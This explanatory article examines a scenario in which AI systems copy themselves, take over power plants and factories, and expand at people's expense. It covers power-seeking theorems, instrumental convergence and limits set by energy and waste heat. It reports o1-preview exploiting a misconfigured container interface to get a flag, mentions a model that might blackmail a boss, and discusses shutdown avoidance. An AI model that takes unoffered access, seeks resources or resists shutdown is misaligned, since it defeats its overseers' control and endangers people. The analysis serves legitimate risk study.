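# AI systems that expand into land, energy and materials, and the danger if later generations evolve unpredictably

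## What the threat scenario says

In one scenario that researchers describe as a risk of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), AI systems copy themselves from computer to computer, gain control of power plants, mines and factories, and use them to build more of the same. The growing stock of machinery takes land, energy and materials that people need to live. Even if people beat the expansion back, or engineers show that a given system is safe, the danger can return, because each new generation of systems differs from the last in ways nobody chose. No AI system has yet expanded physically on its own. Parts of the scenario rest on measurements, but much of the rest is extrapolation.

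The scenario combines five claims, and each can be true or false:

1. AI systems can copy themselves, or people can copy them without permission.
2. AI systems can gain control of physical production.
3. Their goals, or a process of selection among them, favour expansion.
4. The expansion reaches a scale that harms people.
5. Later generations change unpredictably, so safety shown for one does not carry over to the next.

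If a thief runs a stolen model on rented servers, the first claim is true but the other four remain open. Companies could hand mining, power and manufacturing to AI managers by ordinary contract, and industry could then grow to a harmful size without any unauthorised copying. AI systems could also run thousands of factories and have no reason to build another. The complete scenario requires all five claims, but their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied, because the claims are not independent. A system able to run a mine without help, for example, could very likely copy a file as well. Multiplying five even chances to get about 3 percent would ignore this dependence.

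### Moving and expanding

An AI system can spread by moving or by expanding. It moves when it runs on more of the world's existing computers, or when mobile machines under its control range over more land. It expands when it adds to the world's stock of computers and machines by building power plants, mines, factories and data centres. Moving can be as fast as sending a file over a network, but it stops when the available hardware runs out. Expanding is limited to the pace of construction, but only expansion can push demand for land, energy and materials far beyond what existing machines use.

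Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a widely known blog essay on AI takeover, contains both processes. It supposes that a system with roughly human intellectual abilities arrives around 2036, and takes its estimates of the computing power needed from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. On those figures, whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal in number to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. At this stage, the copies run only on computers that already exist. Later in the essay, they expand by earning money, obtaining property where nobody can switch them off, and building factories and robots there. The essay argues that lacking bodies would not be a great obstacle, because software can recruit and pay human allies and operate machines remotely.

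The population figure is a projection for a hypothetical system. The essay lists possible ways to go from renting servers to running a first factory but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is to work, which makes this the weaker half of the argument. It also sets aside why AI systems would pursue any of this, so it doesn't support the claim about goals or selection.

The literature often uses "replication" for two different processes. Self-copying means that an AI system starts a working copy of itself on another computer, without building anything physical. Physical replication means that machines, usually a whole network of factories and robots, produce more machines of the same kinds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risks, defines "autonomous replication" as the ability to make copies, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles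 without human help, which includes earning the money to pay for this. Autonomous replication involves no construction either, but it requires much more than self-copying, because a model can transfer its files and still fail to pay for the server.

### Closure

How far a physical system can replicate without people depends on closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can produce without outside supply. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, treated closure as a central problem in its design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, which was to grow from a 100-ton "seed" using only lunar materials. The designers compared every component the factory needed with what it could produce, and added a machine to make anything that was missing. Each new machine needed parts of its own, which the factory might not be able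 to make either, so the designers had to repeat the comparison.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a book-length survey of the field, divides the requirement for closure into matter, energy and information: a system has to shape all its own materials, power the work, and direct it. The factory must also make enough of every part, and make them fast enough. Preliminary studies of non-replicating factories in space estimated 90 to 96 percent closure. Engineers call the parts that must come from outside "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that human bodies need and cannot make. At 96 percent closure by mass, a system that builds 1,000 tons of machinery needs 40 tons from outside, and whoever supplies them can stop production by withholding them.

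Microchips top most lists of vitamin parts because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. This is a nuisance for a lunar factory, which can have chips brought by rocket, but it is more serious for AI systems because they run on chips.

Full closure is possible in principle. Freitas and Merkle point to the factories of the United States, which together can make more factories. People staff those factories, but Freitas and Merkle count any system that produces all of its own structure as self-replicating, whoever controls it. That definition is reasonable, but the scenario also requires that the network could go on without human workers or against their wishes. Even with 100 percent closure, a replicating system still draws ore and energy from its surroundings, and that draw is the source of the harm in the scenario.

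### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

People once doubted that a machine could reproduce at all. To build a duplicate, the objection went, a machine must contain a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on for ever. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann had a way out by 1948. Freitas and Merkle set out his design as four parts:

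- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose blueprint it receives;
- a copier, B, which duplicates a blueprint without acting on it;
- a controller, C, which switches the other two on in turn;
- a blueprint, written f(A + B + C), which describes the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The controller first starts the copier, which makes a second blueprint. It then starts the constructor, which reads the blueprint and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally the new machine receives the second blueprint. The whole process is

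(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C),

where the right-hand side is the offspring. The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as plain data to copy into it. Because the copier duplicates the blueprint without reading it, the blueprint never has to describe itself, and the regress disappears. Biologists later found the same double use in living cells, which both translate their DNA into working parts and copy it for their descendants.

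The blueprint can also describe an extra device, D, which may be anything the constructor can build. The machine then makes a D along with each copy of itself, making it a general-purpose factory. It can also evolve, because an error in the blueprint alters the offspring and the copier passes the error on to every later generation. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, von Neumann cared only about reproduction that allowed such "inheritable mutations". An error in the description of the copier or the constructor will probably end the line, but an error in the description of D produces offspring that behave differently and still reproduce, which is the basic mechanism behind the claim that later generations could evolve unpredictably.

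Von Neumann's result is a logical one. His informal version of the machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts, which it picks up and joins, so the problem of closure never arises. His rigorous version occupies a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and a single machine with its blueprint needs about 200,000 squares. No computer ran even a simplified form until 1995. Neither version deals with fuel or repair. The design therefore removes an argument that machine reproduction is impossible, but it gives very little indication of how hard the engineering is.

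For present-day AI, the copying half is easy. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, notes that a model cannot normally read its own weights, but one with access to a file system could copy the file that holds them and start a new instance. The computer that receives the file does the building half. This kind of self-copying works because many suitable computers already exist, much as von Neumann supplied the parts in his machine's world.

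### From grey goo to AI

NASA's lunar factory was a hopeful use of von Neumann's idea. The best-known warning about self-replicating machines came in 1986, when the engineer Eric Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation* that tiny replicators could outcompete plants and bacteria and destroy the biosphere within days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* proposed a more sober name, ecophagy, for the consumption of the biosphere by self-replicating machines that use it as raw material. Drexler later played the danger down. He still held that physics permits runaway replicators, but argued that molecular manufacturing does not need them, according to the news report *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) traces a similar worry about software through Farmer and Belin,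 who argued in 1991 that artificial life could evolve beyond human control, and Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that capable goal-directed systems would have incentives to acquire resources.

### Two routes to expansion

Omohundro argues that a capable system may gather money, energy and computing power whatever its final goal, because they help with almost any aim. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence. Grey and Segerie give the example of a system that manages a supply chain. It lines up backup suppliers, prefers to have its own computers and resists shutdown at busy times because these things keep the goods moving, and it needs no desire for power to behave this way.

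Farmer and Belin's argument runs through natural selection, which does not require a goal of any kind. Systems whose behaviour happens to lead to more copies become more common. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- variation: individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour;
- differences in reproductive success: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment;
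- heredity: offspring resemble their parents in what affects survival and reproduction.

In a 1985 version quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the three conditions jointly necessary and sufficient. They don't mention genes or cells, so software can meet them.

Lo and Zhao think that AI systems increasingly meet these conditions. Families of models multiply when companies deploy them or train new models to imitate them, they vary through training, and they compete for computing power and capital. But Hintze points out that exact copies of a weight file carry no variation, so a population of them cannot evolve. Selection could still favor some existing models over others, but no new variants would arise. A successful test of self-copying is therefore no evidence that later generations will change. They would change only if something altered the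 copies, such as retraining or a system that edits its own successors.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which produces systems that flatter and obey, and that the drive to grab resources belongs to organisms that had to compete for them. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) likewise argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. The paper it criticises, *Evolvable AI* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, warns of AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, but it also distinguishes cases in which people control reproduction from cases in which selection arises in an open environment. The main disagreement is over whether people will keep that control, which they could lose through unauthorised copying, for example. The argument from usefulness is weaker against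 the concern that AI could gather resources to achieve a goal, because an obedient system given an ambitious task could do this too.

Selection is also one reason safety might not last. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, people can establish helpful behaviour by restricting which systems they deploy. Once the restrictions end, the behaviour gradually erodes unless people keep rewarding it. This result comes from a model, and it supports only part of the claim about later generations, because a regulator could plan for erosion in a known direction. To show that the changes are unpredictable, researchers would have to find that tests on one generation poorly predict how the next behaves.

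### Which evidence bears on which claim

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Measured or extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can copy themselves, or people can copy them without permission | Capability tests; observation of deployed systems | Largely measured |
| They can gain control of physical production | Tests of self-building machines; economic models; observation of deployed systems | Measured for small machines, modelled for whole economies |
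| Goals or selection favour expansion | Arguments about goals; evolutionary theory; observation of deployed systems | Mostly argument, with some observed behaviour |
| Expansion reaches a harmful scale | Physical calculations; economic models; present use of land and power | Limits calculated, growth extrapolated |
| Later generations change unpredictably | Evolutionary theory; experiments with digital replicators | Measured in small programs, extrapolated to large AI systems |

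The evidence is most direct for copying, which researchers can test by experiment. It is weakest for control of production, and this also weakens the claim about scale. Researchers can calculate how much land or sunlight a growing stock of machines would take up, whether people or AI systems own them, but that calculation doesn't show that an AI system could ever start building them.

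## Arguments about what a capable AI system would want

The claim that an AI system's goals would favour expansion rests mainly on reasoning, most of it about instrumental convergence.

### From any goal to more resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argues that a system that seeks some goal has a reason to model its own workings and improve them. As it improves, it will tend to express its goal as a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. It then has reasons to protect that function from changes, protect itself from damage, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. He points out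 that most people have a good reason to file a tax return, though few have a "drive" to do so.

Put together, the two papers give an argument that AI systems would take resources from people. It needs six premises:

1. The system has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, and it chooses actions that it expects to advance that goal.
2. Intelligence does not settle what the final goal is, so a very capable system could have a goal that gives people no weight.
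3. Matter, energy and computing power raise the chance of reaching almost any final goal.
4. The system is capable enough to recognise this and to obtain them.
5. Obtaining more costs the system less than it gains, measured by its own goal.
6. Its goal does not give people's needs enough weight to outweigh the gain from taking what they live on.

Without the last premise, a system might gather a great deal and still leave people enough.

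Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human, could in principle have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build such a system. Bostrom accepts that if designers succeeded in giving a system the goal they wanted, people could predict its behaviour from that goal.

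He also considers whether a system with a modest goal would stop early. A system that has to make 32 paperclips can, after making them, use extra resources to count them repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside and the system has nothing better to do, it carries on. Similarly, a system that cares only about one small region of space could use distant resources to build defences around it.

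These examples depend heavily on resources being easy to obtain. A small penalty for each check would soon stop the paperclip system, because each check gains it less than the last. Bostrom acknowledges that an agent without the technology to gather resources easily may find it not worth the effort, and that rivals of similar power complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands.

An agent also won't necessarily do everything that would help it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that resources would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue them, and that many will pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses power. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the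 law and other people's welfare. An AI system with several goals could hold back for similar reasons. The threat scenario requires something close to the third claim, but most arguments for instrumental convergence support only the first two.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this reasoning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the world is a set of states, each with a reward. At each step, an agent chooses an action that leads to a next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward. Future rewards count for less because they are multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

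In this model, power is the ability to do well under many different reward functions. For a state s, Turner and colleagues define it as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the total reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the present state, because power concerns only the future. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

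Turner and colleagues then compare states by the options they offer. One state offers at least as many options as another if, after swapping the labels of some states, every course open from the second is also open from the first. They prove that the state with more options has at least as much power under most reward functions, and that moving towards more options tends to be optimal. "Most" here means that, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other.

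A small example shows why this happens. An agent that maximizes long-run average reward can switch off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and reach any of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. The switched-off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, or three quarters, even though no reward function gives any special value to survival.

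The result depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines designers replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the example had nine harmless final states instead of one, the count would reverse, and three quarters of the orders would favour switching off. If an agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. If it would not, Dreamland gives designers a simple way to make it harmless.

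Turner and colleagues proved theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and Thorstad finds little argument for this in their paper.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

An optimal policy is a mathematical ideal, whereas developers produce real AI systems by training. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner treats optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents", then tries to extend the theory to learned policies. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the tendency to seek power does not require perfect optimisation and also appears in a broad class of decision-makers that designers can redirect towards different goals by changing a setting. They suggested that advanced systems trained by reinforcement learning,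 in which rewards strengthen successful behaviour, might belong to this class, but labelled this speculation.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a further extension by Krakovna and Kramar. Training usually leaves several possible goals that fit the training data equally well. Under their assumptions, a system that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown when it meets a new situation. *The Veto Variable* also cites a warning from Turner himself, who has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Reward changes a system during training, but that does not settle what the finished system aims at, if anything. It is still an open question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

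Thorstad's other main objection is that counting reward functions leaves out how developers choose them. A person who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her, and most ways of shuffling moral values among these actions would rank another action above helping. It does not follow that an ordinary person will probably attack her. Developers do not choose rewards at random either, so the share of reward functions that favour power does not show how likely a real system is to seek it.

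This objection seems right, but how much it matters depends on how closely training controls what a system learns. The count hardly matters if systems end up near the intended goal, but it becomes more informative if training often leaves them with goals that nobody chose, because the actual goal is then closer to an arbitrary draw. The theorems can't show which of these is the case.

### Would it leave Earth alone?

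Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model in 2015 that deals directly with resources. As Thorstad describes it, the model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to maximise its total utility. Some regions offer a "cheap lunch", a way of acting that returns at least what the agent invests. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it will strip it of resources whenever this increases its utility elsewhere. If it does care, but the region's best and worst states differ by at most c in utility, it will still strip the region once the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

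Thorstad finds this unsurprising, comparing it to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. The outcome in the model depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live. He expects designers to make that weight large, which would lead the agent to move resources towards people. But setting a weight in a toy model is much easier than giving a trained system a dependable concern for people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects the takeover scenario, but it also argues that nobody can state human values completely enough to program them.

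Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* counts the book among works that use instrumental convergence to conclude that a superintelligence with goals unlike ours would treat people as obstacles and be able to remove them. Yudkowsky had made the argument about sunlight in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

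The essay answers a common reassurance. The solar system is so large, the reassurance goes, that a superintelligence would have no need of Earth. Suppose it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement that engineers call a Dyson sphere or shell. To leave Earth its sunlight, it would have to leave a gap. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and lies about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of sunlight it intercepts is

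π(6.4 × 10⁶)² / 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a little under half a billionth. Sparing Earth looks extremely cheap.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI system would still be giving something up, however small the share. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which the essay puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. If he did, it would be because he wanted to, and the size of his fortune would explain very little. The point is narrow but sound. The size of the solar system can't protect people from an AI system that gives them no weight, though it does mean that a little weight would be enough.

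### Why trade might not protect people

People might instead trade for their sunlight. The law of comparative advantage, credited to David Ricardo, shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the country of Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania, which is slower at both, needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

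The calculation compares trading only with leaving each other alone, and omits the possibility that Freedonia removes the Sylvanians and uses their land. Ricardo's law could not protect working horses after cars arrived, because a horse's work was no longer always worth its feed. People could likewise produce something a superintelligence wants, but less of it than machines would produce with the same land and sunlight.

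The dispute then comes down to a comparison. Let L be what the system would gain by using people's land and energy itself, T what it gains by trading with them, C what it would cost to remove them, including the risk of failure, and K the value it places on their welfare, all measured by its own goal. It leaves people alone if

T + C + K > L.

Comparative advantage shows only that T can be above zero. Once machines outperform people at everything and can remove them with almost no effort, T and C may both be too small to matter, and people's safety would then depend on K.

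### Reasons it might spare people anyway

One reply is that K could easily be large enough. If a system values its achievements roughly in proportion to the energy it uses, sparing Earth's sunlight would reduce what it could achieve by about half a billionth, so a concern for people only slightly larger than that would outweigh the loss. Many people in rich countries want chimpanzees to go on living independently and accept some expense for it, although chimpanzees can offer almost nothing in return. A system that learned from human writing, and that developers trained to help people, might well keep some of that attitude even if training failed in other ways.

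Yudkowsky answers that a slight general generosity would not be enough, and that the system would have to care about people in particular. Arnault would run out of money before he had made even three billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible uses for $77 than that. Training on human text does give more reason to expect a system to care about people than there would be if its goals were arbitrary. But the system might show this concern in ways that people would hate. Yudkowsky estimates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would keep everyone alive. A system that cared only about keeping people alive could do so and still take most of the land.

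Another reason for hope is that a superintelligence could get resources from space. Asteroids contain metal, and solar collectors in orbit don't compete with farms for land. People rarely fight ants for resources because they would gain so little, and a superintelligence might likewise find it easier to go around human settlements than to seize them.

This reply is weakest for the early stage of expansion. Earth is the nearest source of matter and energy, and it already has mines, power stations and factories. Bostrom's sketch of expansion also begins with the home planet before moving to nearby planets and other solar systems. Until a system has launched much equipment, Earth's resources are nearly all it can reach, rather than half a billionth of the total. It would build its first rockets and collectors from Earth's materials, and that work would release waste heat on the planet where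 people live.

At that stage, the main drawback of sparing people is delay. A patient system without rivals would lose little by growing slowly for a few decades, so even a slight concern for people might make it wait. Competition changes this because, as Bostrom notes, a late starter may find that rivals have already claimed everything within reach. Each system therefore has a reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer to spare people.

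The bargaining reply relies on self-interest rather than kindness. It supposes many AI systems of comparable power, none of which could seize the world without great risk. Each could become rich by selling its work, and would want secure property rights to protect it from the others. Taking everything from people would weaken those rights. Each would also expect newer systems to overtake it, much as workers expect to grow old, so it would have some interest in rules that protect those who can no longer compete. People could then live on investments and pensions, as retired people do now.

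All this raises C in the comparison above, but the argument is most convincing while people and their institutions still have real power. Later, AI systems could keep property rights among themselves and leave people out of the agreement. European settlers in the Americas had elaborate property law and still took land from the people who already lived there. Even lawful behaviour might not protect people who own little, since machines could outbid them for land and energy. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might suspect it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, which could change its incentives depending on what it guesses about the simulator.

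### Does selection for usefulness remove the danger?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects a much earlier step in the argument, the idea of a system that directs everything toward a single goal. Besides arguing that people select AI for usefulness, it relies on the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine every consequence of every action. Chess allows about 30 moves a turn, so a game of 60 turns has around 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, and the real world has far more. A system that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for rust, termites, earthquakes, power cuts and much else, and for all the ways its solutions could interfere with one another.

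According to the paper, language models avoid this problem by going straight to steps that are plausible given what people have written, and that sense of what is plausible includes human values. A model asked to maximise paperclip production might design a better factory, but the paper puts the chance that it would propose human flesh as raw material at zero.

The frame problem does rule out a perfect maximiser, but a system can be dangerous without being perfect. Chess programs beat every human player, although they cannot examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either. An agent also doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to work out that more money or computing power would probably help. The figure of zero is a judgement rather than a measurement. By the paper's own account, a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. The paper's argument relies on guardrails,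 which are trained-in refusals of unethical requests and actions, to prevent this.

Yudkowsky starts from much the same fact about selection and reaches the opposite conclusion. He writes that if OpenAI built a system that went off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Customers pay for systems that solve hard problems, which takes persistence. Selection for usefulness could therefore produce systems that obey instructions about what to do but are relentless in how they do it.

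His main example from a real model is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1-preview, run before the company had added its safety measures. The model had to break into a program running in a container, an isolated software environment, and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. The container failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake let it reach the interface that controlled the containers on the host machine. It listed them, found the broken one and briefly tried to repair it. When this failed, it started a new copy of the container with a command that printed the flag, then read the flag from the logs. OpenAI said the test system's outer security did not depend on blocking access to that interface and had held.

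In the incident, a trained model took access that nobody had offered because it helped with the assigned task. This single episode gives no evidence that a model would gather more resources than a task needs. Researchers could test for that directly by giving models tasks they can finish with what they have, leaving spare computing power or passwords within reach, and counting how often the models take them. Models should take these extras across unrelated tasks if instrumental convergence already shapes their behavior, but only when the instructions call for it if selection for usefulness produces only obedience. A low count would be reassuring about the tested models, but much less so about the superintelligent planners Bostrom describes.

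## Calculations of energy, land and heat

Physics largely determines how many machines Earth can hold before people suffer, and a few well-known quantities provide much of the answer.

### Earth's energy budget

The Sun supplies almost all the energy that warms Earth's surface. In 2022 the physicist Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, put the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre (W/m²) and the share that Earth reflects, its albedo, at 29.3 percent. Earth catches sunlight as a flat disc would, but its surface is four times the area of that disc. By arithmetic, the average square metre absorbs

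1,360 × (1 − 0.293) / 4 ≈ 240 W.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight over its whole surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m². It emits nearly the same amount to space as infrared radiation, which keeps its temperature fairly steady.

People use far less, about 18 trillion watts (2 × 10¹³ W) by Murphy's figure. Nearly all of it ends as waste heat, whether it powers a motor, a furnace or a computer chip. Spread evenly over the planet, that heat works out to about 0.04 W/m², roughly one part in 6,000 of the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

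Direct heating by machines is a negligible part of today's climate problem. Murphy puts the heat imbalance behind present climate change at about 1 W/m². Waste heat from today's energy use, averaged over Earth's whole surface, is 0.04 W/m², so the imbalance is about 25 times larger (arithmetic). Murphy describes it as ten times larger because his figure for waste heat, 0.1 W/m² in the year 2000, when energy use was lower, divides the heat by the area of Earth's disc.

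### A hundred times present energy use

A hundredfold rise in energy use would bring the added heat to about 4 W/m², close to the extra heating that climate scientists expect from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. A hundredfold rise is about 6.6 doublings. At 2.3 percent a year, Murphy's round figure for past growth in energy use, each doubling takes 30 years and the whole rise takes two centuries. If self-building machinery doubled every year, the rise would take less than seven years, though estimates of how fast it could double differ widely.

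A standard approximation gives the resulting warming:

ΔT ≈ S × F / F₂ₓ.

Here F is the added heat and F₂ₓ is the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide, both in W/m². S is the climate sensitivity, the warming that such a doubling eventually causes. Climate scientists' central estimate for S is about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. By this arithmetic, a hundredfold rise in energy use would warm the planet by about 3 °C, with the same likely range. That much warming would badly damage farming and coastal cities but would not come close to killing everyone.

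Murphy's own formula gives a lower answer. With w for the waste heat averaged over the whole surface, it becomes

T = [(240 + w) / σ]^(1/4) + 33,

where T is the surface temperature in kelvins and σ, the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting w to 4 raises the temperature by only about 1 °C (arithmetic). The formula fixes the greenhouse effect at 33 degrees, whereas in reality warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. These feedbacks account for most of the difference between 1 °C and 3 °C, and the response of clouds is the largest source of doubt about the exact figure.

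Machines release heat locally, so a region dense with factories would warm far more than the global average. The oceans also delay the full warming by decades to centuries. An industry that doubled every year could raise energy use a hundredfold, and then a thousandfold, before the climate had fully responded to the first increase. Energy use would therefore be a better warning sign than the global average temperature.

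### Would the oceans boil?

Writers on AI risk sometimes suggest that expanding machines could boil the oceans. A thousandfold rise in energy use, about ten doublings, would add roughly 40 W/m² (arithmetic). Murphy's formula gives about 10 °C of warming for this increase. The sensitivity formula gives 30 °C, but it assumes that each extra watt has the same effect as the last, and there is no good reason to trust that assumption so far from present conditions.

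At this level a runaway greenhouse could begin. As a planet with oceans warms, more water evaporates, and the vapour blocks more of the outgoing infrared. Eventually the escaping heat reaches a ceiling and further warming no longer increases it. If the planet absorbs more than this, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated. Models that treat the atmosphere as a single column put the ceiling at very roughly 280 to 310 W/m². Three-dimensional models tend to put it somewhat higher for Earth, because dry regions let extra heat out. A thousandfold rise in energy use would bring the total from sunlight and machines to about 280 W/m², the bottom of the single-column range. That might not start a runaway greenhouse, but the margin would be too thin and uncertain to rely on.

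Even then, the oceans would take centuries or millennia to evaporate. The nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, gives their mass as 1.36 × 10²¹ kg and their heat capacity as about 6 × 10²⁴ joules per degree. Heating the oceans to 100 °C and then evaporating them would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. Machines using a thousand times today's energy would need nearly 6,000 years to release that much heat, even if none of it escaped to space. At ten thousand times today's energy use, Earth would absorb about 350 W/m² more than it could radiate under a limit of 280 W/m², and the oceans would evaporate in about 650 years (all arithmetic). In either case, people would die of heat and hunger long before the oceans were gone.

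Murphy calculates that Earth's average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years if energy use kept growing by 2.3 percent a year. He intends this as proof that such growth cannot last. He points out that past growth relied on a rising population and a one-time store of fossil fuel. An industry of self-building machines would not need more people, so only part of his reasoning applies to it.

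Heat also limits the machines. The forum essay *Prediction* argues that an uncontrollable AI would cover Earth's surface with computers, whose heat would make life nearly impossible. A commenter replies that computers work best when cold and would work better in orbit around the Sun. Cooling is also difficult in space, because heat can leave only as radiation. A flat radiator at 27 °C that emits heat from both faces needs an area of about one square kilometre per billion watts (arithmetic). Still, a system maximising its computing power would have a reason to leave Earth well before its heat boiled the oceans.

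### Solar power and dark panels

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is new heat. A plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three watts of heat for every watt it delivers, two at the plant and one where the electricity is used. A solar panel turns sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway into electricity, which becomes heat somewhere else. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, therefore call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for computing.

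Dark solar panels add heat by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Suppose that the ground receives an average of 200 W/m² of sunlight, that bright desert sand reflects 30 percent of it, and that a panel reflects 10 percent and turns 20 percent into electricity. The panel then delivers 40 W/m² of electricity and absorbs 40 W/m² more than the sand did, so it adds one watt of heat for each watt of electricity. Over a forest that reflects only 12 percent, it adds about a tenth of a watt per watt of electricity. For the same electricity, solar power therefore adds between a thirtieth and a third as much heat as a fission plant.

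This advantage cannot support endless growth. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) modelled Earth-like planets whose inhabitants' energy use grows exponentially. At about 1 percent a year, the planets become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from a star or from the planet. Over 1,000 years, such growth multiplies energy use about 20,000 times (1.01^1000). Starting from today's energy use, the result would exceed all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. To keep growing on solar power, a civilisation would have to collect sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet, which would add heat as fusion does.

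### How much land would the panels need?

Freitas also estimates the solar power available on land. He assumes 400 W/m² of visible sunlight for eight hours a day, and panels that cover every continent and convert 30 percent of that light. The result is 6 × 10¹⁵ W, about 300 times present human energy use, or 8.2 doublings. The panels' output averages 40 W/m² over day and night, the same as the desert panel above. At that rate, meeting present energy use would take about 500,000 square kilometres of panels, about the area of Spain (arithmetic). The table applies these figures to larger multiples of present energy use, and all its entries are arithmetic.

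| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Heat added if fission, fusion or fuel supplies it | Share of land needed if panels supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 0 | 0.04 W/m² | 0.3% |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 0.4 W/m² | 3% |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 4 W/m² | 33% |
| 300 times | 8.2 | 12 W/m² | 100% |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 40 W/m² | More than three times all land |

The last column somewhat overstates the need for land, because much present energy use is fuel whose heat is wasted in engines and power stations. But it leaves out mines, factories and roads, and the poor sunlight in polar regions.

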